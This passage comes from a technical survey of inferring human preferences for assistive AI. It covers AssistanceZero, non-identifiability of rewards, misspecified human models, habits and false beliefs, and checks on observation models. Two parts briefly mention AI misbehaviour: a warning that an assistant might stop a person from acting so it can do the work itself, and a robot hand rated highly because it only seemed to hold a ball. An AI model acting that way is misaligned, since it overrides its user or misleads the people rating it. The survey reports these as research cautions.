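| Assistant | House completed | Person's place and break actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
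|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because the reward was too noisy. The assistant receives reward for the person's actions as well as its own, and even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong. Early in training, most of the blocks it places are mistakes, so it learns to do almost nothing. The best version received reward only for its own actions, plus extra reward for choosing the right block types. They warn that rewarding only the assistant's own actions could lead it to stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

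Learning to predict the goal was not enough to fix PPO. Adding goal prediction to the training of the best version lowered the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%. Searching ahead with the predictions seems to have made the difference. It helped mainly during training, since AssistanceZero built just as much (27.3%) when it chose actions directly from the network without search.

In a smaller test, the full AssistanceZero network contributed 25.2%, while a version without memory of earlier steps contributed nothing. A third version, trained without a penalty for changing its goal predictions, contributed 18.1% and overfitted to the houses it had seen most recently.

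Training took a lot of computation, with about 8.2 million steps of play and 100 simulations at each step. The assistant also had an advantage because it was tested with the same model of a person that it had trained with.

### Eight models of the person

The simulated person serves as the observation model, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions. Two learned to build houses by maximising reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO version had a bonus for randomness, which makes it approximately a softmax model. Three learned to imitate recorded players, one from recordings of people building alone, one from recordings of people building with a human assistant, and one from both. The recordings covered 18 games by five people. The last three versions used a method called piKL, which combined each imitation model with a tree search for actions that earn reward.

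Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions, so lower is better. For the imitation and piKL models, the table shows the versions that used all the recordings. The predictions are for people building alone.

| Model | Cross-entropy | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
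| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models built too fast and predicted people poorly. The imitation models predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated and led them into situations missing from the recordings. The piKL models predicted almost as well and built at nearly human speed.

The PPO result is evidence against softmax models not fitted to human behavior, but it doesn't show that every softmax model would do as badly. If the cross-entropies use natural logarithms, as is usual, a uniform guess over 20,000 actions would score about 9.9. The PPO model did worse than that, so it must have given very low probabilities to actions people often took. A lower β would have reduced the penalty for such errors.

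The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the reward-maximising models did worst. The choice of human model therefore affected how well an assistant worked with partners it had not trained with.

### The study with real players

For the final experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL model based on all the recordings. They compared the resulting assistant, AssistanceZero, with one that learned by imitation in two stages, similar to the early training of a chatbot. The imitation assistant first learned to predict builders' actions from 10,000 simulated games, then learned to copy a human expert assistant. When the piKL model simulated the person, AssistanceZero built 26.0% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. The imitation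 assistant built 2.9% and reduced them to 241.

Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human assistant. Participants did not know which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, with these averages and 90% confidence intervals:

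| Assistant | Rating |
|---|---|
| imitation | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided p < 0.05). They were especially impressed by how it learned from corrections. If the assistant had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove others.

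The study shows that an assistant trained on data from only five people can help other people build houses it has never seen. The study does not separate the effect of the belief from the effects of the search, the human model or the training method. The 27% figure comes from simulated people. All 16 participants worked from a plan on the screen, so people who are still deciding what to build may be harder to help.

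## Checking whether the observation model can be trusted

An observer can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach the wrong belief if the observation model describes the partner badly. More data from the same partner may not expose the problem, because a model that predicts every action correctly can still assign the partner the wrong reward.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases. A pair is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π completely, so it can predict every action and gains nothing by watching longer.

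A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π is then compatible with every reward function. Suppose the partner in the two-item example always fetches A and stops. They may want A and choose the best plan. They may want B and choose the worst plan, which is also to fetch A. Or they may want nothing and fetch A out of habit. All three descriptions predict the behaviour perfectly.

This matters for a robot that acts on the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the robot follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible. This is because a policy's loss under R plus its loss under −R always equals the gap between the best and worst policies under R. Under "wants A", the best route earns 2 and the worst earns −1, a gap of 3. A robot that fetches both items loses 1 if that reward is right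 and 2 if its opposite is right. The two losses add up to 3 for every route, so at least one of them is always 1.5 or more.

A natural reply is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any program for a compatible pair can also produce π with a few extra instructions, because it only has to apply the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. But a program for π needs only a few more instructions to produce one of these pairs:

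- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

All three are therefore among the simplest explanations of any behaviour. Reversing the signs in the true pair also adds almost nothing to its length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's reward from its opposite. Including running time as well as program length in the measure of simplicity does not help.

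They also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than these three, because a sensible account of someone's biases has to specify details such as why an irrelevant number influences what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair has a very short description.

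To choose between the pairs, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. A softmax with a known, positive β contains a strong one. It implies

R(τ; θ) − R(τ′; θ) = (1/β) log [P(τ | θ) / P(τ′ | θ)]

so the frequencies of the partner's choices determine the differences in return. Tasks with a known reward can supply a weaker assumption. They show how the partner plans, provided the partner plans the same way when the reward is unknown. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions.

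Even a perfectly rational partner's actions can leave their reward function ambiguous. In an example from the paper, Alice calls Bob's bet in poker with a strong hand that only four tens could beat. She may want to win money and think four tens unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The call is rational under both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. Seeing how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards would help only if we make assumptions about what carries over from one hand to the next.

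### What a small modelling error can do

No observation model of a person is exact, so the observer needs to know whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, and give conditions under which the reward error stays small.

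They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the partner's real policy π and the assumed policy π̂:

KL(π ‖ π̂) = Σₐ π(a | s; θ) log [π(a | s; θ) / π̂(a | s; θ)]

The observation model's error is zero when the model π̂ matches the partner's actual behavior, and large when the partner often takes actions to which π̂ assigns low probability. The observer infers the reward θ̂ that makes the observed trajectories most probable under π̂. The error in the inferred reward is its squared distance from the true reward θ, ‖θ̂ − θ‖².

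The negative result holds for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any dataset. For every ε above zero, there is a possible partner whose policy stays within ε of the model in every state and under every reward. The squared error in this partner's inferred reward is still more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. Each observed action is also this partner's single most likely action in the state where it was observed.

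A version of the paper's example shows how this can happen. The partner picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. The observer sees 0.99 and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but a partner with that reward is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in an interval a trillionth wide around 0.99. The interval is so narrow that the KL divergence is only about 0.01.

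But this partner would pick a number from the interval only about 6 times in 10,000. The observed number is the most likely only in that the probability density peaks there. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial because it places the partner's quirk exactly where the data fall.

Their positive result assumes that policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that, for any action, a graph of log π(a | s; θ) against θ bends downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Then, on average over datasets,

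E ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π ‖ π̂)]

where the divergence on the right is an average over the states the partner visits, under the true reward only. They also assume that the data would identify the reward uniquely if the observer had the correct model.

The printed proof has a gap because it treats one average as if the data came from a partner with the inferred reward instead of the true one. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. Let L(θ′) be the average of −log π̂(a | s; θ′) over the partner's actions. L(θ′) equals the entropy of the partner's choices, which does not depend on θ′, plus the divergence between those choices and the model's predictions under θ′. So at the true reward, L exceeds its minimum by at most KL(π ‖ π̂). Because of the curvature, L also exceeds its minimum there by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ‖². Combining these two inequalities gives the bound, and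 this argument requires only the observer's own model to be log-concave.

For example, suppose the returns of two options differ by an unknown amount between −2 and 2, with a softmax at β = 1. The curvature c is then at least 0.105, so if the KL divergence is 0.01, the inferred difference is off by at most 0.44. Because the bound is on the squared error, the divergence must fall to a quarter of its value to halve this maximum error.

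Whether the condition holds depends on the form of the likelihood. A softmax over whole trajectories satisfies it in a deterministic task if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights have a limited range, and the routes differ enough in their features to reveal every weight. A softmax over Q\* can violate it, because Q\* is the value of the best of several plans, and the best plan may change as θ changes. In a 3 × 3 grid described by Hong and colleagues, moving up is the best action only when θ is below 4 or above 6. Someone who moves up could therefore have a low θ or a high one, and an observer who reports only the single best estimate may pick the wrong range.

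Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases cause. If the partner misjudges the transition probabilities by at most Δ, summed over outcomes, the divergence is at most 2|A|R_max Δ / (1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. These bounds are too loose to use as estimates. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, a Δ of 0.01 gives a bound of 750.

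Their experiments show much smaller effects. In three gridworlds, a simulated partner could head for a distant goal with an unknown reward or stop at a nearer one with a reward of 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The partner either underestimated this risk or discounted later rewards too heavily, while the observer modeled the partner as a softmax planner with neither bias. In all three grids, small divergences between the observer's model and the partner's actual behavior led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. There, the observer had to infer the pad's position by watching a simulated pilot who misjudged the engines or was still learning.

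For the last test, 10 people played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained one policy to imitate all of them. They then mixed this policy into the observer's near-optimal model, and the error in the inferred position fell as the policy's share grew. This is encouraging, but the test made improvement easier than it may be in practice, because every step moved the model directly towards the players' actual behaviour. An engineer who fixes one bias may leave another in place or make it worse. Each experiment also had only one unknown reward parameter.

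### Errors in the discount rate and the transition probabilities

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate ask which modelling errors still allow an observer with unlimited data and a completely flexible reward function to infer a reward that ranks policies correctly. They find that the observer can still do this with a wrong β, as mentioned earlier, but not with a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

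For example, even a tiny error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Suppose we assign an arbitrary number Φ(s) to every state s and add γ̂Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ̂ is the discount factor the observer assumes. Over a long trajectory, discounted by γ̂, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₁), which is the same whatever the partner does. They therefore don't change the behaviour that the observer's model predicts, and no amount of data can rule them out. But if the correct discount factor is γ, a bonus of (γ̂ − γ)Φ(s′) remains on every move. With γ̂ = 0.95, γ = 0.9 and Φ = 100 in some state, each visit to that state appears to be worth an extra 5. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, the bonus can be too, however small the error in the discount factor. Errors in the transition probabilities leave a similar bonus.

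In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate measure how far the inferred reward is from the true one instead of requiring both to give the same ranking. They again conclude that mild misspecification can cause large errors.

This appears to contradict the bound that Hong and colleagues prove because the two analyses give the observer different amounts of freedom. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify the reward, which rules out an arbitrary Φ. An observer that only has to learn whether items are worth 0 or 3 is close to that situation, while one that learns a separate reward for every state is closer to the one Skalse and Abate describe. Restricting the reward hypotheses therefore protects against errors in the observation model, but it makes it more likely that the true reward is not among them.

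### Biased behaviour can be informative

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrational planning, each by changing one part of the equation that defines optimal values. For example, lowering the discount factor gives a myopic partner, and raising the probability of good outcomes gives an optimist. Simulation let them compare the inferred reward with the true one. They point out that with real people, researchers would have to work out the true reward from behaviour or from what people say, and both may be biased.

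The first test used 20 random MDPs with 10 states, two actions and 64 reward hypotheses. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 actions and knew exactly how the partner planned. The score was the log loss, −log P(θ | τ) for the true θ, so lower is better. After 30 actions, the observer inferred the reward significantly better from a biased partner than from a fully rational one for seven of the eight biases, each at its best setting (p < .001). The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, in which people weigh losses differently from gains and are less sensitive to differences between large amounts. Using the best of several settings for each bias tilts the comparison in the biases' favour.

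An observer can learn more about the reward from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour, because a rational partner often does the same thing under many rewards. If a partner always takes the better of two options, the observer learns which is better but not by how much. At β = 1, a softmax partner takes the better option 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% if it is 3, so the observer can infer the size of the difference from enough repeated choices. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while softmax behaviour identifies it completely. The proof assumes that the observer knows the partner's policy, whereas a single noisy choice may reveal very little.

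The clearest results come from a simulation in which a car had to merge between two others. The car planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead and had one of four possible rewards. An observer that learned nothing about the reward would have a log loss of log 4, or 1.386.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of a single estimate to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
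| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

At 7 steps, the car merged in much the same way under every reward. At 3 or 5 steps, a car with a strong enough preference for speed left the road to overtake, which revealed that preference.

The benefit depends on using the right model. When Chan and colleagues' observer wrongly assumed a softmax with β = 10, inference became much worse, and this effect was far larger than the differences between biases. Sometimes the observer would have done better to keep its prior. The two-item example shows how this can happen. Suppose the partner wants both items but looks only one item ahead and stops after A. With equal priors, the log loss is 1.10 before the observation. Afterward, it rises to 2.07 if the observer assumes a softmax with β = 1, and to about 20 with β = 10.

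In many cases, however, the observer did better than with the softmax even when it assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, or the wrong kind of myopia for a myopic partner. Part of this advantage may come from fixing β at 10. Fitting β reduced the harm from some biases in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, so a fairer comparison would have fitted the softmax too.

### Mistakes that repeat

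Besides following mistaken plans, people often repeat the same mistake. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who has taken a slow route to work four days in a row. If the observer already knows that the commuter wants to get to work quickly, a softmax over trips still predicts the fast route for day five, because the earlier trips don't affect the prediction.

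They apply the softmax to whole policies instead:

P(π) ∝ μ(π) exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the policy's expected return, and μ(π) is a base distribution that gives how common each policy would be if returns did not matter. Each partner keeps one policy throughout. When the base distribution's parameter α is low, most policies are nearly deterministic. The observer updates its belief about the partner's policy after every action and uses that belief to predict the next one.

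Suppose there are only two routes, and let x be the probability that the commuter takes the slow one. If β J is 2 lower for always taking the slow route than for always taking the fast one, the distribution over x is

P(x) ∝ x^(α−1) (1 − x)^(α−1) exp(−2x)

With α = 0.2, the value Laidlaw and Dragan use, the predictions are:

| Slow trips seen so far | P(slow) with a softmax over trips | P(slow) with a distribution over policies |
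|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The difference also affects what the observer infers about rewards. Suppose the commuter might instead prefer the slow route for its scenery, and just as strongly. Under either model, one slow trip favors this preference by 3.9 to 1. After four slow trips, the ratio is 242 to 1 with a softmax over trips but only 6 to 1 with a distribution over policies. The later trips add little under the policy model because someone with a habit repeats it regardless of why they formed it.

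A real task has far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a state and a random vector and outputs action probabilities, so that each vector gives a different policy. They sample 50,000 policies, generate a trajectory from each, and train a second network on these trajectories to predict the next action from the earlier ones. None of this needs human data if the reward is known.

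In tests on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a cooking game, the softmax predicted no better than chance in any of three kitchens. The distribution over policies had only the current game, about three minutes long, to learn a player's habits from, but it did nearly as well as an imitation model trained on other recordings of people.

Part of the softmax's failure came from people standing still, which accounted for most of their actions. When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded these actions, the softmax predicted better, but still not as well as the other two models. They set β at 10 to keep the simulated players competent, rather than fitting it to human play. The experiment is good evidence that people's errors repeat, but it doesn't show how well the softmax would have predicted if β had been fitted.

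Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robot players with each model. The robots trained with the distribution over policies worked better than those trained with the softmax, but their partner was a policy that imitated people, not a real person. Every test used a known reward, so none measured whether the distribution over policies improves reward inference. They expect it to, but leave this to future work.

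### Partners with wrong beliefs about the world

Some mistakes come from a sensible plan based on a false belief. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine separate these from other errors by giving the partner their own transition probabilities, which may differ from the real ones. The partner chooses actions by a softmax over soft values computed from the probabilities they believe.

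Suppose a partner at a fork can go left to item B or right to item A, and 80% of the time takes the path they believe leads to the item they want. If the partner goes left, an observer who assumes the partner knows the layout has evidence of 4 to 1 that they want B. But if there is a 30% chance that the partner has left and right mixed up, the probability of going left is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 if they want B and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38 if they want A, so the evidence for B falls to about 1.6 to 1. If the chance of a mix-up is 50%, the partner is equally likely to go left whichever item they want, so going left is no evidence for either.

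Reddy and colleagues learn the partner's beliefs from tasks in which the reward is known. They search for the transition probabilities that make the partner's actions most likely, then hold them fixed while inferring the reward in a new task. One training task is usually not enough. For example, if the partner was trying to reach a certain square, their actions fit a belief that every action leads straight there. Several tasks with different goals rule out such explanations. A prior that keeps the beliefs close to reality can also rule them out.

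In a simulated gridworld, learning the partner's beliefs first, from tasks with a known reward, made it possible to recover accurate rewards even when those beliefs were badly wrong. An observer who assumed the beliefs were correct could not do this. Learning the rewards and beliefs together did better than random but much worse than learning the beliefs first. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since the joint method has no task in which the reward is known.

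Twelve people then played Lunar Lander. Their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game than in the one they were playing. To help them, the researchers worked out where each input would have taken the lander in the slower game, then chose the action in the real game that came closest to that result. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale (p < .01).

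The assistance also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which could make the game easier for anyone, regardless of their beliefs about its physics. A comparison with a version that only slowed the lander would have separated this effect from any benefit of accounting for those beliefs. The study with people tested assistance rather than reward inference.

The same problem arises when people judge behaviour instead of producing it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that people rated highly because, on video, it seemed to be holding a ball that was actually behind it. An observer who knows what the raters believed can count the rating as approval of holding the ball. In Lang and Forré's theory, each rating is a sum of feature values, weighted by how strongly the person believes each feature is present.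 The ratings determine all the values if those beliefs vary enough. For example, if people always believe that two features occur together and to the same degree, the ratings determine only the sum of the two values. Lang and Forré do not test the theory experimentally, and specifying what a rater believes may be as hard as specifying how a partner plans.

### Four checks

An engineer can look for these problems before relying on a helper. Each of the following checks can reveal errors that the others miss.

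One way to test the observation model is to set aside some complete trajectories and have the observer predict each action in them from the ones before it, averaging over its belief about the reward. The score is the average of −log P(action). Useful baselines are a uniform guess, the overall frequency of each action, and an imitation model if there is enough data to train one.

A bad observation model can be as accurate as a better one. Of the 20 calibration trips from earlier, 14 were for A, one was for B and five were for both. Softmax models with β = 1 and β = 5 both predict "fetch A" every time, so both are right on 70% of trips. But the average log loss is 0.75 with β = 1 and 2.01 with β = 5, compared with 1.10 for a uniform guess. The β = 5 model does worse than guessing because it assigns ordinary mistakes almost no probability. Mistakes that recur in the same state are also a sign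 of failure, even if the average score is good, because they suggest that the partner has a habit or a false belief. Passing this check does not show that the inferred reward is right, because a wrong reward paired with the wrong planner can predict equally well.

**Researchers can test the observation model on a reward they already know.** They give people a reward, such as points for certain items, and run the inference as if it were unknown, using a different task from the one that set β. The model fails if the inference gives the true reward a higher log loss than the prior did, or if the observer is right much less often than its confidence implies. For example, a well-calibrated observer that is 95% confident in each of 20 tests would get 12 or fewer right only about three times in a million. Smaller errors are harder to detect, since the same observer would get 17 or fewer right about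 8% of the time.

**One check is whether the decision changes when the assumptions do.** The range for β should cover every value that is plausible given the calibration data, which is roughly 0.3 to 1.56 for the 20 trips above. After the partner fetches A and stops, the probability that they want B falls from 0.49 at the bottom of this range to just over 0.05 at the top. Bringing B is worthwhile only if that probability is above 0.25, so the better choice depends on β, and a helper that can only bring B or leave it fails the check.

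If the helper can ask first, on the terms given earlier, asking is the best choice throughout the range. This is also true if the partner could carry only one item, in which case the probability runs from 0.53 to 0.34. The engineer should vary β and the choice set together, because two changes that don't affect the decision separately may reverse it together. When no action is best under all plausible assumptions, the helper can look for one that is never much worse than the best.

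**Testing with real partners.** A simulated partner built from the observation model shares its errors, so the final test needs people who did not supply the training data. It should compare the helper with no help and with a simple rule, such as acting on the prior. It should also measure whether people got what they wanted, because a helper can finish quickly by ignoring them. The observation model may be wrong if the helper improves results in simulation but not with people, or if people undo its actions or work around it. Trying several simulated partners first, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with AssistanceZero, can catch some failures without recruiting anyone.

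### When no hypothesis fits

All these checks take place before the helper starts work, but a new partner may want something that is not on its list. Confidence-aware methods look for this during the task by updating the joint belief over rewards and β, introduced earlier, after every action:

b′(θ, β) ∝ b(θ, β) π(a | s, θ, β)

If β is low under every hypothesis, none of them explains the behaviour well, and the robot should rely less on its belief about the reward.

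*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses this to help a drone avoid a walking person. When the person stops behaving as predicted, the inferred β falls, the predicted positions spread out and the drone stays farther away. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to people who push a robot arm to correct it. If no feature the robot knows about explains a push well, the robot changes its reward estimate only slightly.

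In the two-item example, suppose the partner fetches whichever item is running low, and over six trips this produces A, B, A, B, A, B. No hypothesis covers a want that changes from trip to trip. With equal priors, the beliefs are:

| β | wants A | wants B | wants both |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed at 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | below 0.000001 |
| fixed at 1 | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.046 |
| inferred, equally likely at first to be 0.2, 1 or 5 | 0.388 | 0.388 | 0.225 |

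The observer with β fixed at 5 is certain that the partner always wants the same item, although the partner has fetched each item three times. The observer that infers β ends up assigning a probability of 0.987 to β = 0.2, the lowest value available, and its belief about the reward stays much closer to the prior. Under all three hypotheses, the partner has earned less than someone choosing routes at random would earn on average.

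A careless partner could have produced the same six trips. The softmax scores each trip separately, so the sequence has the same probability in any order, and the regular alternation does not affect it. Noise and a missing hypothesis both appear as choices with low returns, which lower the estimate of β.

More observations will eventually average out noise but cannot supply a missing hypothesis, so the observer needs to tell the two problems apart. To do this, it has to look for a pattern in the partner's apparent mistakes. If the partner were choosing between A and B by tossing a coin, six trips would alternate perfectly only one time in 32. A link between the trips and something else, such as which shelf is nearly empty, would be stronger evidence that the partner has a purpose the hypotheses leave out.

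A low β can indicate that the partner's true reward is missing from the observer's hypotheses, but only if the partner's behaviour looks poor under every listed reward. If the partner wants an unlisted cup that stands next to A, they will go to A every time, and the observer will infer a high β and a strong desire for A.

Trusting the belief less also does not always make a robot more cautious. A low β makes the drone consider a wider range of possible positions and keep more distance, but it moves the helper's belief about whether to bring B closer to the prior. In the last row of the table, the probability that the partner wants B is 0.61, above the threshold of 0.25, so the helper would bring B even on the trips when only A is running low. When β is low under every hypothesis, the helper needs a separate rule, such as asking the partner or taking only actions that are easy to undo.
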